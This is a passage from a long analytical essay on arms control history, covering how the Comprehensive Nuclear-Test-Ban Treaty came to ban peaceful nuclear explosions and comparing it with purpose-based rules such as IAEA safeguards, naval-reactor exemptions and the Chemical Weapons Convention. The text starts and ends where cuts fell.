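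Public anger then changed the politics. China tested a weapon on 15 May 1995, days after the parties to the NPT had extended it indefinitely. In June the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight more tests in the Pacific. Protesters disrupted French embassies, and shoppers in several countries boycotted French wine. The Pentagon wanted the treaty to allow tests of up to 500 tons, but on 4 August the JASON group, a panel of scientists that advises the government, reported that explosions below a kiloton would do little to keep warheads safe.

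On 10 August France told the conference that it would accept a "truly comprehensive prohibition". The next day President Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban". Britain followed in September and China in March 1996. Russia resented the decision and formally agreed only in May.

The treaty set the limit at zero partly because the five nuclear powers could not agree on any other number. China rejected the American view that an explosion equal to 1.8 kilograms of TNT amounted to zero, and the other nuclear powers wanted to allow much larger explosions. Clinton therefore had to choose between a real zero and a limit high enough to help designers develop new weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2008) lists six conditions that he attached to his choice of zero, including modern weapon laboratories and a readiness to leave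 the treaty if the government could no longer certify a key type of warhead.

### Leaving "explosion" undefined

Australia proposed the treaty's central wording in March 1995. Article I, as reproduced in the University of Oslo's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, bars parties from conducting "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Parties must also prevent such explosions anywhere under their jurisdiction or control, and may not encourage or take part in one. The quoted phrase also appears in the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, whose drafters added "or any other nuclear explosion" to stop governments from calling a test peaceful.

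The United States and Britain supported this wording before August 1995, when both still hoped the treaty would allow small nuclear explosions. That August, they announced that they now interpreted the same text as banning nuclear explosions of any size. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, so this interpretation does not appear in its text.

In June 1995, India had proposed a definition that would ban, among other things, "any release of nuclear energy" caused by assembling or compressing nuclear material. The nuclear powers objected that this would also forbid them to use their weapons in war. Other critics pointed out that it might cover laser fusion, a laboratory technique that India wanted to develop. Johnson writes in the UNIDIR history that India's version would have permitted PNEs. This seems doubtful, because a device for digging a canal releases nuclear energy through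 the same compression as a bomb.

Most governments probably did without a precise definition because it would have forced them to declare which laboratory experiments they meant to continue. Pakistan's foreign minister complained about the vagueness on 28 March 1996. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Thirty-Third Plenary Meeting* (1996), he wanted a clearer explanation of "zero yield" and would not accept a separate understanding among the five nuclear powers. Austria's delegate thought the text did not need to close every loophole, since the public would react strongly to anything that broke the spirit of the treaty.

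The legal scholar Christopher Evans (2020), in *Remedying the Limitations of the CTBT*, concludes from the ordinary meaning of "explosion" that Article I covers any nuclear device that explodes, whatever its yield and whether its purpose is military or peaceful. The article does not cover computer simulations or subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Indonesia had proposed banning laboratory tests and simulations too, but dropped the idea in February 1996. Because the rule ignores purpose, it allows a weapons laboratory to compress plutonium to maintain its warheads but forbids a gas company from firing a nuclear device to make a storage cavity.

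### China's case for an exemption

China had asked from the beginning for an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions (PNEs). Its outline, *Basic Structure of a Comprehensive Test-Ban Treaty*, first circulated in February 1994, sets aside a section for peaceful uses and PNEs. China's proposed ban applied only to weapon tests.

China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, made the full case for permitting PNEs on 28 March 1996. He argued that no arms control treaty should hinder the peaceful use of science. He said China had a large population and too little energy and mineral wealth per head, so it could not "abandon forever" a technology that might prove useful. He added that the NPT and the Latin American treaty contained provisions permitting PNEs. He accepted that a state might misuse them, but thought a strict approval procedure, with international monitors on site for the whole operation, would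 deal with that.

China had never run a programme of peaceful nuclear explosions. It acknowledged that the American and Soviet programmes had ended amid environmental concerns and with little or no economic benefit, but a Chinese general told the negotiators that this was no reason to ban the technology. The earlier programmes' poor results did not refute China's argument for keeping the option open.

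Sha's legal precedents were weaker because both treaties he cited had left the nuclear powers free to test weapons underground. Under a complete ban, a peaceful nuclear explosion would be the only legal way to find out whether a device worked.

China had already tried some of these arguments at the NPT conference in New York in May 1995. It cited the NPT's promise of PNE benefits, and Australia replied with a working paper co-sponsored by 41 other states from every bloc. The paper stated that nobody had demonstrated any such benefits. It relied on facts that were hard to dispute, such as that the International Atomic Energy Agency had never received a request for a peaceful explosion. China got some sentences removed and added that the Geneva negotiators should take account of "future developments", but did not block the rest. The text had no formal effect, because the conference ended without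 a final declaration.

### Who would be allowed to fire one

China proposed that only the five recognised nuclear powers be allowed to carry out PNEs. India then proposed adding "States Parties which had conducted a peaceful nuclear explosion", a description that fit its own 1974 test. India officially opposed PNEs, but Johnson infers that it wanted recognition as a nuclear power and, not expecting to get it, also wanted to make trouble for China. The amendment exposed a weakness in China's plan. Limiting PNEs to the five would repeat the discrimination that India had objected to in the NPT, while including India would reward a country for testing outside the NPT.

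Pakistan was close to China but opposed any exemption, mainly because India might gain from it. The United Nations' *Conference on Disarmament Opens First Part of 1996 Session* (1996) records Pakistan's view that the treaty must by definition ban all nuclear explosions.

By early 1996 some delegates feared that China would refuse to sign. They looked for a way to mention PNEs in the treaty while ensuring that no one ever carried one out. In February Russia privately circulated, but never formally proposed, an idea from the talks of 1977 to 1980: a moratorium on PNEs until states could conduct them without any military benefit.

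Iran proposed a complete draft treaty on 22 February, which its foreign minister presented as a compromise, not as a substitute for the text under negotiation (United Nations, 1996). The draft banned all nuclear explosions, and even weapon tests that involved no explosion, but it let a state apply to carry out a peaceful nuclear explosion "in exceptional circumstances". The applicant would have to show a real benefit for civilian uses or peaceful research. Four-fifths of the parties would have to agree, and inspectors would verify that the explosion was "purely peaceful". Iran insisted that it did not want to carry out such explosions itself. Several governments that had opposed peaceful explosions took an interest in the draft because they expected no application to win a four-fifths vote.

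### The harm from an exception that nobody uses

Opponents replied that the exception could do damage even if no state ever fired a device, an argument the Acronym Institute set out in April 1996. Applicants would have to show that their explosion was useful and purely peaceful, which would require long research into devices and their effects. Because the treaty would be permanent, the exception would give weapon laboratories a permanent reason to keep their design teams and facilities. Russia's atomic energy ministry and parts of its military already favoured PNEs. If Russia and China started research, the American laboratories could ask for money to monitor it, even if the United States never wanted a PNE of its own.

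Iran's wording also seemed to offer PNEs to every party. Because the test ban would be the later treaty, lawyers could argue that it overrode the NPT's prohibition on nuclear explosive devices for states without nuclear weapons. When delegates asked about this, Iranian diplomats answered ambiguously, repeating that the treaty should not discriminate between states and should also conform with the NPT, which does discriminate.

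The argument about laboratories is weakened by the fact that the nuclear powers were going to pay their weapon designers anyway. Clinton had promised a well-funded programme to maintain American warheads without testing, and Russia later announced a similar one. The Acronym Institute answered that such a programme would probably lose money and credibility over time, unlike a right in a permanent treaty. This is plausible, but it concerns the laboratories' budgets and influence more than what they could learn. With all explosions banned, the laboratories could study a new excavation device only through simulations and non-explosive experiments, which the treaty also allowed them to use for warheads.

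In the UNIDIR history, Johnson credits campaigners with turning Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, Mexico and others against the Iranian and Russian ideas. The campaigners may have hastened the change, but much of the opposition already existed. The United Nations' *France's Decision to Stop Nuclear Testing Campaign Welcomed by Several Speakers* (1996) shows that Sweden had argued on technical grounds for including peaceful nuclear explosions in the ban three weeks before Iran presented its draft.

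Other governments gave their reasons at the meeting on 28 March. Austria's delegate predicted that people would inevitably disagree about whether a PNE was peaceful or military. The Czech delegate rejected PNEs as useless and, above all, not credible. Brazil had fought for the right to peaceful explosions in the 1960s, but its delegate now supported a ban "without exceptions or conditions".

### From a separate article to a review clause

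China next told the other nuclear powers that it would accept Australia's wording for Article I if they agreed to a new Article II, which would have allowed PNEs, "notwithstanding the provisions of Article I", whenever the conference of parties agreed by consensus. News of the offer leaked and opponents mobilised against it. On 28 May 1996 Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, who chaired the negotiations, presented his first complete draft, which had no PNE clause.

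On 6 June, two days before China tested another nuclear weapon, Sha announced that it would accept a "temporary ban" on PNEs. The United Nations' *China Ready to Agree to Temporary Ban on Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (1996) reports that he conceded PNEs were hard to distinguish from military explosions, though he thought the problem could be overcome. He wanted the treaty's periodic review conferences to consider permitting PNEs.

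Canada's ambassador, Mark Moher, still objected on 13 June that including PNEs would give the concept new formal recognition and might encourage research and development, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Thirty-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1996). He suggested that China put its view on record in a formal statement instead. Japan's ambassador described the exclusion of PNEs as "almost consensus". China nevertheless proposed another version of Article II on 18 June. It would have required every review conference to consider PNEs and, if all agreed, the parties to start work immediately on arrangements for approving them.

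Canada then offered to help China rewrite the clause, and the two countries produced a version that the others could accept. Ramaker put it into his second draft, of 28 June, as part of Article VIII, which deals with reviews of the treaty. Under this clause, a peaceful nuclear explosion would become legal only after a long sequence of steps:

1. The treaty enters into force and, about ten years later, the parties hold a review conference.
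2. One of the parties asks the conference to consider permitting underground PNEs. Without a request, the subject does not come up.
3. The conference decides by consensus that such explosions may be permitted, so a single objection ends the matter.
4. The conference works out an amendment that "shall preclude any military benefits" and recommends it to the parties.
5. A separate amendment conference adopts it, again by consensus.

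Until all this happens, Article I bans peaceful explosions as completely as weapon tests. Johnson points out that the clause is stricter than the ordinary amendment procedure, which requires consensus only once. A government might try to skip the review conference by proposing an ordinary amendment, as Mexico had suggested in the spring, but it would still need every other party's consent.

China could describe the same clause as leaving open the possibility of PNEs. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in a summary of the treaty that, at any party's request, a review conference "shall consider the possibility" of permitting them. The passage does not mention that all parties would have to agree twice before PNEs could be allowed.

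The requirement to preclude military benefits resembles the test in Russia's moratorium idea, so in principle it gives the laboratories a similar excuse for research. Johnson answers that an amendment is now too unlikely to justify such programmes. Whether that holds depends on each country's budget politics, because Article I does not forbid designing a peaceful device on paper.

India blocked consensus on the final text in August, mainly because it contained no firm commitment to nuclear disarmament. Australia instead took the treaty to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996.

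### What decided the outcome

The treaty banned peaceful nuclear explosions (PNEs) partly because they were hard to tell apart from military ones, as even China had conceded by June 1996. But the NPT's sponsors had known in 1968 that the devices were alike and still promised to share the benefits of PNEs. Since then, the nuclear powers had decided to give up weapon tests, which made the knowledge from a PNE much more valuable to them, and most governments had stopped expecting PNEs to be worth having.

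The low value of PNEs probably mattered more than the speeches in Geneva suggest. Governments could have reduced the risk by allowing a few explosions of old, proven designs under inspection. If many countries had been running profitable PNE programmes in 1994, some of them would surely have pressed for such a scheme. Instead, China argued for PNEs almost alone, and when Sha made his case in March 1996 he named no projects.

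The low value of peaceful explosions does not fully explain their ban either, because Britain and France also lost an exemption for safety tests, which they thought important. No one could distinguish a safety test from a test of an improved design, and no other state supported the exemption. The comparison is imperfect, since when the two countries lost the exemption in April 1995, they could still hope that the treaty would allow small explosions.

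Bargaining explains the clause in Article VIII better than it explains the ban. Delegates at first assumed that China planned to give up PNEs in exchange for something else, but they began to doubt this as China put more effort and prestige into the issue. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a paper from CISAC, a Stanford research centre, lists two issues on which China stood firm late in the talks, and PNEs are not among them. China wanted to prevent abuse of on-site inspections, and it wanted every state capable of testing to join.

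Disarmament Diplomacy's *Issue No. 6* (1996) reports that in June the five nuclear powers were discussing inspections, entry into force and PNEs in the same private meetings. China may therefore have compromised on PNEs to get more of what it wanted on the other two subjects. Its public statements do not confirm a trade, but on 1 August Sha listed PNEs among the issues on which his government had compromised, according to the United Nations' *United States Calls on Disarmament Conference to Accept Draft Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1996).

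If China had refused to compromise, the other governments would have had to choose between a ban without exceptions and a treaty that China would sign. The early interest in Iran's draft suggests that several would have accepted an exception so that China would sign.

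## How the ban has held since 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) is still not in force thirty years after the UN General Assembly adopted it. It needs ratification by 44 named states, which all had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations. In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, and 188 have signed, according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), a release from the CTBTO, which monitors the ban. The treaty still lacks ratification by nine of the 44: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed.

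Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to "mirror" the American position, according to the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for the treaty. Russia remains a signatory. Under general treaty law, a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. In 2016 the five recognised nuclear powers declared that a nuclear test explosion would defeat the object and purpose of the test ban treaty.

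The American position is less secure than it was in 2016. In October 2025 the United States cast the only vote against an annual UN resolution supporting the treaty, explaining that it was "not currently pursuing" ratification. This does not clearly rule out joining later, so the signatory's duty probably still applies.

### Accusations of secret tests

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the military to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He told a television interviewer the next day that Russia and China were testing in secret. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, then suggested that Trump meant "non-critical tests", which involve no nuclear explosion. The White House had not confirmed Wright's interpretation when the Arms Control Association published *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* that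 December.

In February 2026 the State Department made a more specific accusation, that China had set off a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and was preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct American charge that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for American testing. In March the head of the American nuclear weapons agency said that China appeared to be testing at that scale already (*China's nuke tests "are not small," NNSA boss says*, Axios, 2026).

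American officials have since disagreed in public about how to respond. In May Wright said the United States had no need to resume explosive testing, though the president could choose to (ExchangeMonitor, *Wright*, 2026). In August a State Department official argued that the suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume (Salem, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*, 2026). By October no state was openly violating the ban, and nobody had independently confirmed the American accusations, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

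The evidence for a Chinese nuclear test in June 2020 is thin. The treaty's monitoring network detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. The CTBTO (2026) says both were far below the level of about 500 tonnes at which the network can identify explosions, and that the data cannot establish their cause. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA, notes that the estimated locations are more than a hundred kilometres from China's Lop Nur test site. The Norwegian seismological foundation NORSAR found a signal at the right time whose waves looked somewhat like an explosion's. But some earthquakes look the same from a single good station, and NORSAR would neither confirm nor refute the charge.

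The United States says China muffled the explosion by firing it in a large underground cavity. The most effective muffling on record, in salt, made an explosion look 70 times smaller. Chinese tests at Lop Nur took place in granite and other rock, where Liang reports an expected reduction by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton explosion there might look like one of 8 to 15 tons. A hidden test is therefore possible, but this is not evidence that one took place.

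Russia faced a similar accusation in 2019, when the head of American military intelligence said Russia was "probably" not keeping to zero yield. When he was asked whether Russia was conducting such tests, he replied that it had the capability. Russia denied the charge.

Inspectors could investigate such claims on the ground, but only once the treaty is in force. The Arms Control Association wants the nuclear powers to let one another put neutron detectors at their old test sites in the meantime, to show whether an experiment had started a self-sustaining chain reaction. In October 2026, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* relayed a CNN report that China had raised the idea of mutual visits. The discussions covered US national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents.

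These disputes are about whether a nuclear explosion took place, not about its purpose. Under the PNE Treaty, an inspector might have had to decide whether a gas project was genuine. A neutron detector could settle most of the present dispute without anyone asking what the experiment was for. The remaining disputes are about very small explosions, which are hard to detect under any rule.

### The end of the Article V promise

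The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) still contains Article V, which promises to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions (PNEs). The parties have never amended it, but at their review conference in May 2000 they agreed by consensus that Article V is "to be interpreted in the light of" the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). A government that asked today for a harbour dug with nuclear explosions would be told that the CTBT forbids it.

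An agreed interpretation was much easier to obtain than an amendment, which a majority of the parties, including all the nuclear powers, would have had to approve and ratify. It also carries legal weight, because anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account what its parties later agree it means. Oddly, the parties were interpreting a binding promise in light of a treaty that was not in force, and still is not.

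The wording also leaves a very small chance that Article V's promise will apply again, if the CTBT's parties ever use Article VIII to permit PNEs.

### Whether anyone has called a test peaceful

India, Pakistan and North Korea are the only states that have openly tested nuclear devices since 1996, and none of them claimed a civil purpose such as digging a canal or freeing gas. India fired five devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and this time the government said the tests proved its capability for a "weaponised nuclear programme". That September Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee told the United Nations that India had completed a "limited testing program" and had already accepted the treaty's basic obligation by declaring a moratorium.

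Pakistan tested later in May 1998, presenting its explosions as an answer to India's, and has also observed a moratorium since. North Korea carried out six tests between 2006 and 2017. It announced that the first would contribute to peace and stability on the Korean peninsula, but it had praised a powerful defence capability in the previous sentence, so it was describing deterrence, which is a military purpose.

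North Korea came closer to claiming a civil purpose in May 2010, when a state newspaper announced that the country's scientists had achieved nuclear fusion as a step towards a new source of energy. Two years later the Swedish scientist Lars-Erik De Geer argued from traces of radioactive xenon that North Korea had set off two very small nuclear explosions that spring. Seismologists have disagreed about whether any explosion took place. North Korea never said that its fusion work involved an explosion, so nobody defended one as peaceful.

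The CTBT deserves only limited credit for the fact that India, Pakistan and North Korea did not call their tests peaceful. None of them had signed the treaty, so they did not need to justify their tests under it. All three also wanted their rivals to believe that they had nuclear weapons, and a peaceful label would have made that less convincing. For North Korea, the label would have had no legal benefit either, because the NPT, which it said it had left in 2003, bans nuclear explosive devices of every kind for non-nuclear-weapon states.

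The conduct of Russia and China is better evidence that the rule has stopped states from defending nuclear explosions as peaceful. Both had signed the treaty when the United States accused them of carrying out small nuclear explosions. Neither suggested that such an explosion might have had a civil use, although China had once been almost alone in arguing for PNEs.

### Fusion in the laboratory

A ban that applies regardless of purpose must still define the activity it forbids, and work at the National Ignition Facility in California comes very close to that activity. The facility belongs to the Livermore laboratory, which also ran Plowshare. It mainly helps maintain American warheads without testing, but its results also matter to people who hope to generate electricity from fusion.

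In each experiment, 192 laser beams enter a small metal cylinder and heat its inner walls, which give off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outside of a capsule about the size of a peppercorn. The rest of the capsule shoots inwards and squeezes the two forms of hydrogen inside, deuterium and tritium, until they fuse. Most of the reaction is over in about a ten-billionth of a second.

In December 2022 the fuel for the first time released more energy than the lasers had delivered. Livermore has reported much larger yields since.

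| Date | Laser energy (megajoules) | Fusion energy (megajoules) | Equivalent in TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 0.75 kg |
| July 2023 | 2.05 | 3.88 | 0.93 kg |
| February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 1.24 kg |
| April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 2.06 kg |

The April 2025 shot yielded more than the equivalent of 1.8 kilograms of TNT, the limit the United States had wanted in the test ban before it accepted a limit of zero. No government has treated the shot as a violation.

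The legal basis for allowing inertial confinement fusion is a statement the United States made at the first NPT review conference in 1975. The United States declared that the term "nuclear explosive device" did not cover energy sources that use lasers or particle beams to start nuclear reactions in millimetre-sized pellets, inside a vessel that contains the sudden release of energy without being destroyed. When President Clinton sent the CTBT to the Senate in 1997, the accompanying analysis relied on this statement and listed such fusion among the activities the treaty does not prohibit.

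State practice supports that reading. France ratified the treaty in 1998 while planning a similar laser near Bordeaux, and China has built large fusion lasers. Negotiators also knew about the research and declined to adopt India's proposed definition, which might have covered it.

Arjun Makhijani and Hisham Zerriffi disagreed in their 1998 report *Dangerous Thermonuclear Quest*. They argued that these are explosions in any ordinary sense, that Article I bans "any other nuclear explosion", and that the treaty makes no exception for small ones. They also worried that the research might eventually help someone build a bomb that needs no fission trigger.

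The textual argument against laser fusion experiments is a good one, because neither of the usual replies is enough alone. The first is that the energy is contained, but if that were enough, a government could legally fire a tiny fission device inside a strong steel vessel, which the nuclear powers agree is forbidden. The second is that a laser shot doesn't produce a self-sustaining fission chain reaction, but under that rule someone who invented a pure fusion bomb could legally explode it in a desert. The accepted boundary seems to combine the two, so that an experiment is lawful if it involves no self-sustaining fission reaction and a reusable chamber can hold the energy.

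That boundary does not depend on purpose. A laser shot for warhead research is as lawful as one for energy research, and often the same shot serves both. An outsider can check the chamber, the lasers and the size of the fuel pellet without consulting the laboratory's budget to learn what the shot is for. The treaty's text contains none of these criteria. Governments worked them out elsewhere and have kept to them because the states with the largest lasers all benefit. If yields keep rising, someone may have to decide how large a contained release of energy can be before it counts as an explosion.

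### Asteroids

The peaceful use that people now raise most often is pushing an asteroid off a collision course with the Earth, which Plowshare's engineers never attempted. The usual plan is to set off a nuclear device some distance from the asteroid. X-rays from the explosion vaporise a thin layer of the surface, and the recoil from the escaping vapour nudges the asteroid the other way.

The push can be very small if it comes early. Changing an asteroid's speed along its orbit also changes how long each orbit takes, so the asteroid drifts by roughly three times the change in speed multiplied by the time. A change of one centimetre per second, made ten years ahead, moves it about 9,500 kilometres, which is more than the Earth's radius of 6,400 kilometres.

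A spacecraft can do this without explosives by crashing into the asteroid, as NASA's DART mission showed in 2022. DART changed the speed of a body about 150 metres across by under three millimetres per second. Such an impact may not be enough for asteroids more than a kilometre wide, or when warning is short. The US National Research Council's 2010 report *Defending Planet Earth* concluded that nuclear explosions were the only practical means then available against the largest asteroids.

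Recent work supports the idea of using nuclear explosions against asteroids but does not quite prove it. In 2021 Patrick King and colleagues simulated a one-megaton explosion close to a 100-metre asteroid two months before impact. The asteroid broke up, and less than a thousandth of its mass hit the Earth. In 2024 Nathan Moore's team at Sandia National Laboratories fired intense X-ray pulses at pieces of quartz and glass about 12 millimetres across, which recoiled at around 70 metres per second. The team scaled up these results and estimated that the method could deflect asteroids up to about four kilometres wide. That is a very large extrapolation from such small samples, and real asteroids may be porous, cracked or loose heaps of rubble.

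The obvious next step would be a trial on a harmless asteroid, but several treaties stand in the way:

- The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which is in force, bans every nuclear explosion in outer space. China and France never joined it.
- The CTBT bans nuclear explosions everywhere. Its review clause does not help, because it covers only *underground* peaceful explosions, so an exception for asteroids would need an ordinary amendment that no party opposed.
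- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth or station them in space. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers an interceptor that flies straight to its target, and whether a device built to deflect asteroids is a weapon at all, which repeats Latin America's old argument over PNEs.
- The NPT prevents states without nuclear weapons from having such a device, so they would depend on a nuclear power to act for them.

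In a real emergency, these obstacles would probably not prevent the explosion. The UN Security Council could authorise it, if none of the five permanent members used a veto. A government could also withdraw from the Limited Test Ban Treaty on three months' notice, or plead necessity, a doctrine that can excuse a breach when nothing else will avert a grave and imminent danger. A court seems unlikely to condemn a state for an explosion that prevented a continent-wide disaster.

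The ban's real drawback is therefore that engineers cannot rehearse the one method that might work against a large asteroid, and their first full trial might have to be on one that is heading for the Earth. Everyone shares the resulting risk, which is not zero but is probably small at present, since astronomers have found the great majority of the kilometre-sized asteroids that come near the Earth and none of these is on course to hit it within the next century.

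An exception for rehearsing asteroid deflection would bring back the problem that negotiators in Geneva faced over digging canals with nuclear explosives, because trials would give weapon designers a reason to build and fire new devices. Planetary defence has already affected decisions about old weapons. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the nuclear weapons agency was keeping some surplus warhead components, which it might otherwise have dismantled, until officials had considered whether they could be useful against asteroids.

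## Treaties that do judge by purpose

Governments banned nuclear explosions whatever their purpose, but they allow most other dangerous technologies for some purposes and forbid them for others. Under the NPT, most states may not have a nuclear explosive even for mining, but they may enrich uranium for peaceful purposes. Water companies may own chlorine, which armies have used as a poison gas. Some of these purpose-based rules have worked well for decades, so the difficulty of proving intent cannot alone explain why peaceful nuclear explosions lost their exemption.

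### Counting uranium and plutonium

Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent of the isotope uranium-235. Most nuclear power stations need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent and bomb makers prefer about 90, but the same centrifuges can produce both. Reactors also make plutonium, whether or not their owners want it for weapons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of how technology affects arms control, quotes a 1963 American intelligence estimate that the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme were "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program".

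The IAEA deals with this by counting the material. Its standard safeguards agreement with NPT members, which dates from the early 1970s, requires it to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" in time for other governments to react. That quantity is roughly what a first bomb would take: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For each plant, inspectors work out a balance:

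material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 350, it should have 350 left. If inspectors find only 338, then 12 kilograms are missing, more than enough for a bomb. The inspectors do not have to show what the government wanted the plutonium for, because the agreement covers diversion to explosives "or for purposes unknown".

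Between counts, the agency relies on cameras and seals. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Inspectors can do much of this without learning industrial secrets. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg of the US Atomic Energy Commission suggested that inspectors at a centrifuge plant could stay outside the process buildings and measure the electricity and uranium going in and the uranium coming out.

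Accounting is imprecise at large plants. At a plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year, the one per cent measurement error that the IAEA expects amounts to 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, so inspectors there depend heavily on surveillance. Accounting also covers only the material that inspectors know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them, and in 1997 the agency adopted an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

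The NPT also sets no limit on how highly a state may enrich uranium. By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which had few plausible civil uses, but holding it under safeguards did not in itself break the treaty. Inspectors need access, which war can cut off. In June 2026 the IAEA's director general told its board that the conflict around Iran had damaged the safeguards system (IAEA (2026)).

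Even so, the distinction between fuel and bombs is far easier to police than the one between peaceful and military explosions. A country can run a power station for 40 years without exploding anything. If it diverts fuel, it still has to build a bomb, and inspectors may notice the missing fuel in the meantime. Inspectors have no such interval with a PNE, because the country learns from the explosion at once.

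### The submarine exemption

Safeguards cover peaceful activities, and a warship's reactor is not one. But the NPT forbids non-nuclear-weapon states only nuclear *explosives*, so they may put reactors in submarines. Paragraph 14 of the standard agreement sets out how a government can take uranium out of normal safeguards for such a "non-proscribed military activity":

1. It tells the IAEA about the activity and confirms that it has not promised to use this material only for peaceful purposes.
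2. It undertakes not to make explosives from the material while safeguards are suspended.
3. It agrees with the agency on when safeguards will stop and, as far as possible, for how long.
4. It keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material.
5. It puts the material back under safeguards when it returns to peaceful use.

The agency cannot demand classified information about the submarine, and its agreement does not mean it approves of the military project. No country has completed such an arrangement. Canada might have been the first, but it cancelled its plan for nuclear submarines in 1989.

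Australia is now negotiating one. Under AUKUS, a 2021 pact with Britain and the United States, it plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones. British and American submarines run on weapon-grade uranium, and each reactor probably holds a few hundred kilograms, many times the IAEA's significant quantity. The partners say Australia will receive the reactors as sealed units and will not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel.

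Talks on Australia's arrangement were still under way in June 2026, according to *Agenda item 11* (2026), a statement by the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, on behalf of all three partners. Inspectors had already taken environmental samples in Australia. The partners promise that the agency will be able to confirm throughout the submarines' lives that nobody has diverted their fuel, but how it will do so is not yet public. Inspectors could plausibly seal a reactor before it enters the hull and check the seal in port. A crew could not remove the fuel without cutting the submarine open in a dockyard.

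Brazil is building its own submarine and plans to make the fuel itself. It opened talks with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in December 2021 (IAEA, *Naval nuclear propulsion*, 2024). Its safeguards agreement, which it shares with Argentina, provides for "special procedures" while the fuel is in use. Inspectors will have more to follow than in Australia, because Brazilian uranium will pass through an enrichment plant and a fuel factory on its way to the submarine. But Brazil plans to use low-enriched fuel, which would need further enrichment before it could go into a bomb. The agency has time to work out the details. *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reports that the submarine is now due in 2038, 13 years late, and that the navy says it needs another 194 million dollars a year.

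South Korea joined the countries seeking a safeguards arrangement in September 2026, when it formally asked the IAEA for consultations (The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026)). The Korea Times reported that Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, had said in April that inspectors must be able to check that the material was "only being used as the engine for a submarine".

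China objects to how the agency is handling these cases. On 18 November 2026 its ambassador told the IAEA board that all member states should help decide how to monitor South Korea's fuel. The United States replied that the agency already has authority to negotiate with each country, according to Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026). The analyst Noah Mayhew says opponents of AUKUS had earlier asked for a special committee of the board to write a model arrangement. The UK government's *UK right of reply on behalf of AUKUS partners* (2025) answers that the NPT allows the transfer of nuclear material "at any enrichment level" if the states involved meet their safeguards obligations.

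China has a point about precedent, even though it has an obvious interest in obstructing submarines that its navy would face. Less trusted governments will ask for whatever terms Australia gets, and Iran told the agency in 2018 that it intended to build naval reactors. Paragraph 14 applies equally to Australia and Iran. While the fuel is at sea, other states may have little to rely on beyond a government's promise and a seal.

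### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, applies a purpose test to an entire industry. It defines chemical weapons to include all toxic chemicals and their precursors, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are:

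- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful uses;
- protection against chemical weapons;
- military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity, such as rocket fuel;
- law enforcement, including riot control.

The Chemical Weapons Convention counts every toxic chemical as a weapon unless it has a permitted purpose, so a government cannot escape the ban by inventing a new poison. The Novichok nerve agent that attackers used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was a chemical weapon even though Novichoks were not yet on any of the convention's lists. The parties added them the following year.

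The clause on types and quantities gives inspectors something to check. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of some inks and a precursor of mustard gas. If an ink company buys 50 tonnes in a year and its sales account for only five, the quantity does not fit the stated purpose. Inspectors can ask where the rest went without first proving that anybody intended to make mustard gas.

They could not do this for every chemical, so the convention sorts the riskier ones into three lists, called schedules, and requires governments to declare plants that handle more than a certain amount of these chemicals.

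| Category | Example | Main limit or yearly threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few uses except as weapons | Sarin | At most one tonne in a whole country, for research, medicine or protection |
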